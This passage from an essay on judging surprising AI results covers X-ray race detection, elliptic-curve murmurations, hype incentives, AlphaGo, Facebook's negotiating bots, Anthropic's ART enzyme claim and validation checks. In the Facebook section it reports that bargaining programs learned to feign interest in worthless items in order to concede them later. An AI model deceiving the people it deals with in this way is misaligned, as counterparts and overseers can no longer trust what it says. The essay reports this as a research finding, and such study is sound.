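The remedy depends on the cause. If bedside X-rays lead a model to miss disease, a hospital could adjust the cut-off for bedside images without knowing anyone's race. According to the full title of Lotter's article, correcting for differences in how the images were taken made underdiagnosis less unequal. If the cue is anatomical, adjusting for those differences won't remove it.

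Some remedies don't require knowing the cause, but so far their effects are modest. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, stretched and warped the training images, which made race harder to detect and reduced the disparity in error rates between racial groups by 5.45%. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs before training a diagnostic model. On images from a second hospital, the AUC for reading race from the model fell from 0.62 to 0.59, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 there but rose slightly at the original hospital.

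Gichoya and colleagues recommend that developers measure a model's performance separately by race, sex and age, and that image collections include self-reported race to make this possible. A hospital can count missed diagnoses in each group without knowing whether the model identifies race from bone, body fat or the use of a portable X-ray machine.

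## A pattern in elliptic curves that proved to be real

The models that predicted race from X-rays were reliable, but nobody has fully explained them. In 2020, a group of mathematicians similarly found that simple classifiers could predict a property of equations called elliptic curves with surprising accuracy, but did not know why. Investigating the reason led to the discovery of a new pattern in number theory, and other mathematicians have since proved that closely related patterns exist.

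### Elliptic curves, rank and conductor

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, such as y² = x³ − x. Number theorists are interested in the rational solutions, in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The curve y² + y = x³ + x² + x has only two rational solutions, (0, 0) and (0, −1), while y² + y = x³ − x has infinitely many, including (2, 2) and (1/4, −5/8).

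A straight line through two rational solutions meets the curve at a third, so a few solutions can generate many more. The rank is roughly the number of independent solutions we need to generate an infinite set. A curve has finitely many rational solutions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is 1 or more. No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every curve.

Solutions are much easier to count modulo a prime number p, which means keeping only the remainders after division by p. For y² = x³ − x modulo 5, there are only five values of x to try.

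| x | x³ − x | Remainder after division by 5 | Values of y whose square leaves that remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 and 4 |
| 3 | 24 | 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

That makes seven solutions. Mathematicians add one "point at infinity" to every curve, for a total of eight. They then define

a_p = p + 1 − N

where N is the number of points modulo p. Here a₅ = 5 + 1 − 8 = −2. A negative a_p means that the curve has more points than the typical number, p + 1.

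In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used early computer calculations to conjecture a relationship between a curve's rank and its a_p values. Curves of higher rank tend to have more points modulo primes, so their a_p values tend to be lower.

The last quantity we need is the conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity. A curve degenerates modulo certain primes, acquiring a sharp point or crossing itself, and the conductor is made up of those primes. Similar equations can have very different conductors. Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) gives the example of y² = x³ − 11x + 6, whose conductor is 17. Changing the minus sign to a plus raises the conductor to 100,736.

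### A classifier that worked too well

In *Machine-Learning Arithmetic Curves*, He, Lee and Oliver (2020) described each curve by a list of its a_p values and trained a logistic regression to distinguish curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each a_p by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

The curves were split evenly between the two ranks, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. For conductors up to 10,000, the classifier was right 97.7% of the time with 100 values per curve and 99.1% with 300. When the team trained it on that range and tested it on curves with conductors from 20,001 to 30,000, it was right 92.4% of the time.

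Some of the team's other classifiers failed, with none doing better than 60% at a two-way choice involving the Tate–Shafarevich group, a subtler property of a curve. Another classifier detected with 99.97% accuracy whether a curve had a certain special kind of rational solution, but the team realised that the reason was mundane, since such a solution forces nearly all of the curve's a_p values to be even. To check this, they generated lists of random numbers, some all even and some mixed, and the same type of classifier separated them with 99.8% accuracy.

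They had no comparable explanation for the rank result. Several experts suggested that the classifier was detecting the root number, a sign attached to each curve that is +1 for rank 0 and −1 for rank 1. But it was unclear how anyone could work out the root number from a limited list of a_p values. Later tests also separated rank 0 from rank 2 with 99.6% accuracy, although both should have the same root number.

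### What the averages showed

Kyu-Hwan Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out why the classifiers worked. Pozdnyakov looked at curves with similar conductors, between 7,500 and 10,000, and averaged a_p over all those of the same rank. *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports 4,328 curves of rank 0 and 5,194 of rank 1, counting curves with identical a_p values only once. The team repeated the averaging for each of the first 1,000 primes.

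The average a_p for each rank, plotted against the primes, forms a wave, and the two waves roughly mirror each other. The waves grow taller and longer as the primes increase. Thomas Oliver thought the picture looked like a flock of starlings, and the team named the pattern "murmurations".

The reversal is already visible in a much smaller set. The averages below cover conductors from 200 to 400, with 256 cases of even rank and 190 of odd rank.

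| Prime | Average a_p, even rank | Average a_p, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 29 | 0.04 | −0.97 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 67 | −1.65 | 0.32 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

Number theorists would have expected the odd-rank column to stay negative, because most of those curves have rank 1 and should have extra points. For the rank 1 curve y² + y = x³ − x, the running total of a_p is below zero at every prime up to 97. But the average of a_p over many odd-rank curves at the single prime 53 is positive.

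Chance is a poor explanation for the waves. For rank 0 curves with conductors from 8,000 to 9,000, the team's best-fitting wave is about 2.4 units high near p = 1,800, and the averages at individual primes typically differ from it by about 2.7, so a single point is weak evidence. But if these differences are independent, averaging over 100 neighbouring primes reduces the scatter to about 0.27, far less than the height of the wave.

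The team found the same shape with principal component analysis, which doesn't use the ranks. This method finds the weighted sum of the a_p values that varies most from curve to curve. The weights formed a wave that crossed zero at about the same primes.

The discovery was also partly luck. The team's database, the LMFDB, happened to list curves by conductor, and Andrew Sutherland, one of its managing editors, told Quanta Magazine that the pattern would otherwise have disappeared. Experts usually rescale a_p to stop it growing with p, but Pozdnyakov didn't know to do this, so his waves were large and easy to see.

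### From a picture to a proof

When the team circulated its paper in April 2022, its members half expected to hear that the pattern was well known. Sutherland wanted to see whether it would hold in more data. He considered the LMFDB's 3 million curves too few, so he used collections of 150 million and 300 million and then computed a new one of more than a billion. The waves appeared whether he averaged 15,000 curves at a time or a million.

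The oscillations also kept their shape as the conductors grew. Yang-Hui He and colleagues compare conductors of 5,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 20,000 and 20,000 to 40,000. When they stretch the three plots to the same width, the peaks and crossings line up, although the plots have no curves in common. A fluke in the first range would not be expected to recur at the matching place in the others. Sutherland also found the pattern in other databases, so a fault in the original data was an unlikely cause too.

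Sutherland found similar waves in other families of mathematical objects, including modular forms. He wrote to two leading number theorists, Peter Sarnak and Michael Rubinstein, to ask whether there was a known explanation, but neither knew of one.

Sarnak's student Nina Zubrilina gave the first proof, for modular forms. A modular form is a highly symmetric function with a list of coefficients. Every elliptic curve of the kind studied here has a matching modular form whose coefficients at the primes are the curve's a_p values, but most modular forms do not come from elliptic curves. A form's "level" corresponds to the conductor, and its "weight" describes its type of symmetry, with elliptic curves corresponding to weight 2.

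Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, multiplied each coefficient by the form's root number, which combines the two mirrored waves into one. She then averaged over forms whose levels are close to a large number X and contain no repeated prime factor. As X grows, the average at a prime P depends only on the ratio y = P/X, which explains why the plots line up. For weight 2 the average approaches

β√y − γy + α × [sum of ν(r)√(4y − r²) for whole numbers r from 1 to 2√y]

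where α, β and γ are constants and ν(r) depends on the prime factors of r. Below y = 1/4 the sum has no terms, and the formula is about 7.86√y − 17.03y. This is positive until y reaches about 0.21 and then negative. At y = 1/4 the first term of the sum appears and starts to push the curve back up. Further terms appear at y = 1, y = 9/4 and so on, and the curve continues to oscillate.

Even this proof needed repairs. In *On murmurations*, Nelson, Ross and colleagues (2026) noticed that a factor that changes from term to term was outside a sum, and the later estimates omitted it. The factor equals 1 for weight 2 but not for other weights. They also found a gap in an argument about the long-run behaviour of smoothed averages. They fixed both problems, and the main theorem stands.

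Mathematicians have proved several other cases. *Murmurations of modular forms in the weight aspect* (2023) covers modular forms of level 1 as their weight grows, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) also lists results for Dirichlet characters, which are simpler objects, and for Maass forms, which are related to modular forms.

### What remains unproved

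Nobody has proved the original pattern, which concerns elliptic curves ordered by conductor. Zubrilina points out that elliptic curves make up a very sparse subset of the modular forms of weight 2, so her theorem doesn't explain the pattern in them. An average over all the forms can reveal little about such a small subset, and the best-fitting wave for elliptic curves differs from the one for modular forms. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (November 2026), an essay by one of the discoverers, still described the conjecture as open.

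It is also unclear how much the pattern depends on the order of the curves. Zubrilina wrote that the pattern almost vanishes when researchers sort the curves by other measures of size. *On Murmurations and Trace Formulas* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) cites later work in which Sutherland found weaker murmurations in other orderings.

### How much credit does the model deserve?

The classifier's accuracy gave the team a reason to look, because it showed that the a_p values contained a lot of information about rank, in a form that a weighted sum could pick up. But the classifier did not produce a conjecture or a plot of the waves. People chose to describe the curves by their a_p values, group them by conductor and take averages. An earlier attempt to predict rank from the coefficients of the equations had failed.

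Yang-Hui He and colleagues credit the discovery to a combination of human and machine work, and say the key step was choosing how to represent and average the data. They recall experts saying that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted murmurations in the data they had in the 1950s. More complicated models might have made the discovery harder. Neural networks do detect murmurations, but the signals researchers extract from the networks mostly reflect Mestre–Nagao sums, which are weighted sums of a_p values that number theorists already used to estimate rank.

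*Calabi-Yau at 50* applies a half-joking standard called the Birch Test, which requires, among other things, that an AI make a discovery without human intervention. No major conjecture had yet passed the test. Murmurations clearly fail the automation requirement, but the essay says they fully meet the requirement of producing a problem that serious number theorists still work on.

The result was also easier to trust because the averages need no machine learning. Anyone with a list of curves can calculate them and get the same waves without the classifier. The pendulum program's unexplained variables, by contrast, existed only inside one trained network.

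### Why mathematics is a favourable setting

The a_p values are exact, so they are free of many of the errors that make anomalous results in biology and medicine hard to interpret, such as laboratory contamination and differences in scanner settings.

Exact data can still mislead. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In a running count, the primes that leave 1 first outnumber those that leave 3 at the prime 26,861. Someone who had checked only the first 20,000 whole numbers might have announced as a law that they never do.

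A proof rules out such late exceptions. It also settles the question without relying on the model, because its validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Human readers can miss gaps, as they did in Zubrilina's argument, but a proof-checking language such as Lean requires every step to be written in a form that a computer can verify.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. It concerns how sharply waves can focus. Intense focusing is brief, so waves focus much less sharply at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. The new proof also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the models produced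 the proof on 18 October, a Lean version followed the next day, and OpenAI published both.

With a proof in Lean, a mathematician can know that a theorem is true without trusting the model or following its reasoning, but understanding the proof takes separate work. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to help make sense of them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen presumed that an earlier OpenAI proof extending his own work was correct, partly because of the Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. With murmurations, by contrast, mathematicians could see the pattern and partly explain it long before anyone could prove it for elliptic curves.

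A proof doesn't show that a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found correct solutions that were already in print, as Live in the Future (2026) recounts.

### Is surprising AI output still likely to be wrong?

These results weaken the case for presuming error, but only where a strong test is available. In the earlier probability calculation, a test was strong when few errors could pass it, and almost no errors can pass a Lean check. A surprising theorem that passes therefore deserves belief even if most of the model's attempted proofs are wrong, while there is less reason to believe a surprising proof that nobody has checked.

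Murmurations in elliptic curves have not yet been proved, but an error is very unlikely because the evidence covers more than a billion curves, separate ranges agree, and there are proofs for related families.

The team could not have told from the accuracy of its first classifiers which results were worth pursuing. The one that scored 99.97% relied on a simple fact about even numbers, while the rank classifier, which was less accurate, led to the new pattern.

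## Why the mysterious reading is attractive

When Kyu-Hwan Lee saw a classifier work better than it should have, he asked a student to find out why. In several of the other cases, researchers announced the result first, and the search for an ordinary cause came later, often from critics. None of these researchers seems to have acted in bad faith. But an odd output attracts more interest as a mystery than as a bug, and calling it a mystery takes less work than tracing its source. Authors, journals, university press offices, news outlets and AI companies can all benefit from the mysterious reading, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

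### From the laboratory to the headline

Scientists have a general reason to feature AI in their work. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Qianyue Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and collected nearly five times as many citations. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because well-funded laboratories may take it up sooner. The figures also cover every use of AI, so they don't show whether unexplained results are cited more than explained ones.

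In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt name attention, citation counts and business opportunities as possible causes of careless claims in machine-learning papers. They call these causes uncertain. Their evidence is mostly insider testimony, and they include their own papers among the bad examples.

Lipton and Steinhardt write that reviewers in machine learning prize technical novelty. An experienced colleague once told Lipton that a paper of his needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers that a paper is deep. Other fields offer firmer evidence. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found that papers in psychology, economics and general science that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, even after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia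 and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results. This would fit the data, but citations come after publication and can't show how reviewers judged the papers.

The best evidence concerns press offices. In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University examined 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article it described and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the article did.

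| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it when the release did | News stories containing it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every press release led to the same number of stories, about 69% of the stories with an exaggerated causal claim would have followed a release that already contained one. So journalists added some exaggeration, but most of it was already in the releases.

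This was an observational study, and a researcher who oversells a result to the press office may also oversell it to a reporter. In 2019 the Cardiff group reported a randomised trial of 312 releases from nine British press offices. For some releases, the group suggested edits that brought headlines and claims into line with the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence for 56% of the releases assigned these edits and 52% of the rest, a small effect. Press offices did not always follow the assignment, and when the researchers compared releases as issued, the figures were 60% and 32%. The second comparison is not randomised, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the size of the gap suggests.

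The 2014 study found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, and in the trial, more accurate releases got no less. Press officers may believe that bolder claims get more coverage even though, at least in health news, they don't.

The *BMJ* study used the journal article as its standard, so it could not detect exaggeration in the article itself. That matters here because the phrase "hidden vocabulary" was in the title of Daras and Dimakis's paper. The study also did not cover AI, or mysteries specifically.

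News coverage can also drop a caveat that the press release included. Columbia disclosed in its release that the pendulum program had counted 4.7 variables, but Luntz (2022), in *An AI May Have Just Invented "Alternative" Physics*, reported the answer as four. Luntz ended the story by suggesting that all we needed now was a translator. Without the 4.7 figure, readers had no reason to suspect that the program might simply have been inaccurate.

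Corrections have a harder time. The enzyme critique, for example, drew far less attention than the paper it corrected.

### Three accounts of what people expect

Incentives may explain why somebody offers a mystery, but they don't explain why so many readers find it believable.

Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford offer one answer in *Enchanted Determinism* (2020). They start from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern people had become "disenchanted" because they believed that calculation could in principle master anything. Deep learning is calculation, yet its experts and admirers describe it in magical terms. Campolo and Crawford call this combination enchanted determinism. On this view, a system is so accurate that we should trust its output even though it is too far beyond us for us to ask for an explanation. They trace the attitude through game-playing programs, adversarial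 examples and an attempt to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They argue that it also protects the people who build such systems, because nobody can hold them accountable for something that supposedly can't be explained.

The Columbia release fits this description closely. It paired good predictions with variables in an unknown "mathematical language" and used the accuracy as the reason to believe in the language. The X-ray result fits less well, because the accuracy was real and the researchers had tried hard to explain it. The account explains little about the Apple puzzles, where the dramatic reading made the machine look stupid. Campolo and Crawford chose the three examples they interpret, so their work doesn't show how common the attitude is.

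Lipton and Steinhardt describe almost the opposite fault, too much explanation. Researchers form a hunch about why a method works and state it in their paper as if it were established. Their main example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers to keep their average and spread similar. Its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, wrote in 2015 that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the tendency of each layer's inputs to change as the earlier layers learn. They never said how to measure the shift. Another paper soon repeated the explanation as well known. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added random noise after the rescaling, which made the inputs shift again, and the networks still trained about as well as before.

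Speculation does no harm when it is clearly labeled. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the 2014 paper on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The paper compares dropout at length with sexual reproduction, but keeps the comparison in a section headed "Motivation", where readers are unlikely to mistake it for a finding.

"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" warns about technical terms whose everyday meaning implies a claim, such as "reading comprehension" for a score on one dataset. Similarly, once a paper calls strings that produce consistent pictures a "vocabulary", readers will assume that the strings have meanings, which was the point in dispute.

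In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett apply a well-known psychological finding, the illusion of explanatory depth, to scientists. Most people think they know how a zip or a flush toilet works until they are asked to write down the steps. Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools can strengthen such illusions, because a scientist may mistake a tool's accurate predictions for an understanding of the subject. Scientists in a field that relies on such tools may also start to prefer questions that can be answered with them and forget that there are others.

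People who call a result mysterious admit that they don't understand it, but they can still have the kind of illusion of understanding that Messeri and Crockett warn about, because they may assume that the machine understands it. Chen, for example, said that his team didn't yet understand the program's language, which assumes that it had one. Messeri and Crockett base their argument on earlier research on people and scientific communities. Their warning is reasonable, but they ran no experiment on scientists using AI, so nobody knows how large the effect is.

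### Move 37

People who want to treat an odd output as an insight have a famous precedent. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it played in a place where a strong human hardly ever would at that stage. One of the English-language commentators thought the move was a mistake, but Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and "move 37" became shorthand for a machine finding what people can't.

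AlphaGo's choice of move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol can be partly explained. One of its networks, trained on human games, put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. The program then searched through possible continuations, estimated who would win them, and chose the move anyway. It calculated how unusual the move was separately from how good it was.

Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move, the 78th, and AlphaGo misjudged the position. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% on the next move, and its estimate did not reflect the trouble until move 87. It went on to play several strange moves that were bad, and it lost. A spectator who had learned from the second game to admire odd-looking moves would have admired those too.

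The precedent is also a poor match for most science. AlphaGo had already beaten two professionals at Go, so an odd move from it had a good chance of being strong, and the game would have a winner that same afternoon. The pendulum program had a poor record on systems with more than two variables, and no clear result like a win or a loss would ever show whether its count of the variables in a fire was right.

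### The chatbots that stopped speaking English

In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory and Georgia Tech published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about programs that bargain in English. Two programs had to divide a few books, hats and balls between them. Each had its own private point values for the items, which added up to ten, and neither scored anything without an agreement. The team first trained the programs to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. It then had one program practise against another and reinforced whatever earned the first program more points.

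When both programs kept learning during this practice, their language drifted away from English. In an exchange that newspapers later printed, one of them was generating a statement that the balls were worth nothing to it when it got stuck repeating "to me".

The cause was ordinary. The programs scored points for deals, and nothing in the score rewarded grammar. If one program began to repeat a phrase and still got a good deal, training made the repetition more likely, while its partner adjusted to the new habit. A human partner would have been confused and the deal might have collapsed, which would have pushed the program back towards English. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one of the two programs fixed as an imitation of a human, and returned to training on the human dialogues between rounds of practice. This takes up very little of the paper. Its more surprising result was that the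 programs learned to feign interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so they could later concede it.

The repetition may have carried some information. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Fast Company that programs can invent codewords, and gave the example of saying "the" five times to ask for five of something. This was only an illustration, and the paper does not test it. A researcher could easily have tested it by changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the other program's offer changed.

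By the end of July the story had grown. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and the technology site BGR reported that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that researchers change the settings of an experiment all the time. He was right, although his own talk of codewords had probably contributed to the story.

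The story that Facebook's chatbots had developed their own language kept circulating after it was corrected. In June 2022, IFLScience opened its report on DALL-E 2 by saying that researchers often don't know precisely how their algorithms solve problems. Its examples were the programs that identify race from X-rays and the Facebook AI that "began to develop its own language", and it said DALL-E 2 might be another. The three cases have little in common. The X-ray effect had held up in many tests but was still unexplained, while the drift in the chatbots' English had been explained from the start. For DALL-E 2, people were still arguing about whether there was anything to explain.

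### Who found the repeats, and what are they?

A more recent dispute concerns a reported discovery rather than a failed model. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published by Anthropic on 23 September 2026, announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Copies of its Claude model, working as agents that each carried out a task on their own, had found an unusual arrangement of DNA in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The company said that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, and called the pattern "reminiscent of CRISPR". In bacteria, CRISPR is a defence that stores scraps of viral DNA between repeated sequences and uses them to recognise the same virus later. Biologists turned it into a tool for editing genes.

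*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team gave agents a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and asked them to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21.5 hours, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports. The find came from a side investigation. An agent reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that it could see repeats "by eye". After a count of the repeats, the agent looked for anything similar among known systems and in published papers.

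The company named the system ART. It consists of a known type of enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. In published data from one phage, short RNAs copied from the repeats made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats are unlikely to be a mistake in the sequence database.

Nobody knows what ART is for. Anthropic's team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on the system's RNAs. The comparison with CRISPR is based on ART's layout, but ART lacks the cas genes that accompany CRISPR repeats. Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and that all of them cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a sensible reason to investigate, but YciO also looked very much like another enzyme, and it doesn't do that enzyme's job.

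The summary line on Anthropic's own page says that the enzymes' function is still unknown. Constantin put this in the headline. A summary on SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It’s Made Its First Discovery* (2026) says the enzymes work "in a new way", which nobody had shown. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reported that the function was unknown but still called the work "a major advancement", on the grounds that the AI had done it mostly alone. Three stories are too few to establish a tendency, but all three writers had access to the same caveat.

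Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had made the discovery first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times story, brought the claim to a wide audience. Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large phages, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). The group had known of the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. It had shared unpublished material with Claude while writing code and drafts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that material.

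Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) recounts that Mestre later told CNN the two findings were "essentially the same". He did not accuse the company of taking his work on purpose and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had drawn on a good deal of earlier knowledge and human direction.

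Much of this can be true at once, since a group can know about a pattern for a year without it appearing in the literature. Outsiders can't yet compare Mestre's unpublished drafts with Anthropic's report or check the company's statement about its training data. Dated files could establish when the Copenhagen group saw the repeats, but not how Claude came to notice them.

Neither side doubts that the repeats exist. Anyone with the phage sequences can count them, and Mestre's claim, if anything, supports the pattern while weakening the case that it is new. In the disputes over the cancer microbes and the enzyme labels, by contrast, critics said the output was wrong.

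The other disagreement is over how much the find matters. The biologist Lucas Harrington wrote that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that his post went viral and that the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed it. The same article accepts that sifting 200,000 candidates for the few that merit a closer look is real science, and calls it notable that a general-purpose chatbot did it. It blames AI companies for presenting their systems as discoverers instead of tools, which leaves people arguing only over whether each result is a breakthrough or a failure.

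How much of the work the agents did depends on whether we count only the search or also the analysis that followed. The search ran without human intervention, but in the analysis Anthropic's scientists gave the directions and Claude wrote and ran the code, according to the technical report that Bot Mutiny quotes. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely", which is more careful than "autonomously discovered" and probably closer to the truth.

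A company that sells AI obviously stands to gain from calling a strange result a "discovery," but the evidence that it does gain is only circumstantial. No study has measured whether such announcements bring in customers or investors.

### What a habit of dismissal would cost

Reporting a result that nobody can explain also helps because it gives other people something to check, as OPERA's report, Chen and colleagues' unrounded estimates and the San Diego team's open tables all did. If these researchers had waited until they understood everything, some of the mistakes might have stayed in one laboratory's files.

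Critics have incentives too. "A Knockout Blow for LLMs" is as much a headline as "Alternative Physics", and Harrington's objection travelled widely within days of the announcement. The dispute then became news, as in Hunt (2026), *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*. A quick dismissal takes little effort and sometimes attracts a large audience, so it deserves the same checking as the claim it attacks.

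Anthropic's announcement mentions CRISPR along with two other oddities of nature that changed biology, restriction enzymes and a heat-resistant enzyme from a hot spring. All three were picked after they had proved important. Biologists have seen a great many strange repeats, and most have not led to a medicine, so the list is weak evidence about ART's chances.

But someone had to record the first repeats. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka were sequencing a gene in *E. coli* and found a short sequence repeated at regular intervals beside it. They described it at the end of their paper and said its biological significance was unknown. In 2003 Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist at the University of Alicante, realised that the stretches between such repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and proposed that they were part of an immune system. Eric Lander recounts in *The Heroes of CRISPR*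 (2016) that four journals rejected Mojica's paper, *Nature* without sending it out for review, before a fifth published it in 2005.

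## Checks that separate a discovery from a failed model

Ishino's team could report its repeats without explaining them, because anyone could sequence the same stretch of DNA and see them. A strange output from a model needs more checking before it is reported, since the pattern may exist only in the model. The table lists seven checks, roughly from the easiest to the most decisive.

| Check | What it can exclude | What it can miss |
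|---|---|---|
| Known-answer test | A method that fails even where the answer is known | Failure on problems unlike the test problem |
| Simple baseline | A complex model that adds nothing | Leakage and confounders, which can help both models |
| Rerun with new random starts and data splits | A lucky run | Any fault in the data, since every rerun uses them |
| Shuffled labels or empty inputs | A procedure that scores well when there is nothing to find | A confounder |
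| Inspection of individual errors | Bugs, corrupt files and wrong labels | Faults that the person looking doesn't recognise |
| Independent data | Quirks of one dataset | Errors that both datasets share |
| Separate measurement | Errors in the original instrument or model | Errors common to both methods |

The program that estimated 4.7 variables for a double pendulum failed the check in the first row of the table. Failing a quick check like this can save months of laboratory work, although passing one proves little.

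Reruns matter because training is partly random. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2023) cites an experiment in which 16 identical training runs gave test accuracies from 9% to 99%. Fixing the random-number seed makes runs match but hides this spread. It is better to change the seed, redraw the split between training and test data, and report the full range of scores.

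A model retrained on shuffled labels should score no better than chance. Repeating the shuffle m times also gives a p-value, which is the probability of a score at least this high if there were nothing to find:

p = (number of shuffled runs that score at least as well + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

If 4 of 999 shuffled runs match the real score (invented figures), p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The shuffle has to come before every step that uses the labels. Suppose a team uses the true labels to pick the 20 most promising of 10,000 genes and shuffles only afterwards. The shuffled runs will score at chance and the real score will look impressive, although choosing the genes with the true labels inflated it.

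Empty inputs can test whether data processing creates a false signal. In the study of tumour microbes, normalisation turned columns of zeros into values that a model could use to identify the type of cancer. Running the processing on empty columns would have revealed this.

Inspecting individual outputs takes an afternoon. If a fault affects one output in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one example (1 − 0.9³⁰). The sample should also include correct answers, because a model can be right for the wrong reason, and checking only its errors would miss this.

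### One neuron against a deep network

In August 2018, *Nature* published a deep network by DeVries and colleagues that forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. The journal's news site said that artificial intelligence "nails" such predictions.

A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock. The team divided the area around each earthquake into cells. For each cell, they gave the network the sizes of the six independent components of the stress change and the negatives of those sizes, 12 numbers in total. The network returned the probability that the cell contained an aftershock. It had six layers of 50 nodes and 13,451 parameters, although *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019) notes that later papers called it a "compact model".

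In *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) first reproduced the network's score. They then replaced the network with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single node, and gave it one input, the sum of the sizes of the stress components. They also tried a version without any stress calculation, using only the distance from the fault rupture and the average slip (how far the two sides of the fault moved past each other).

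| Method | Adjustable numbers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress, the classical measure | – | 0.58 |
| Deep network | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The last model fits on one line:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀(distance) + 1.16 log₁₀(slip)

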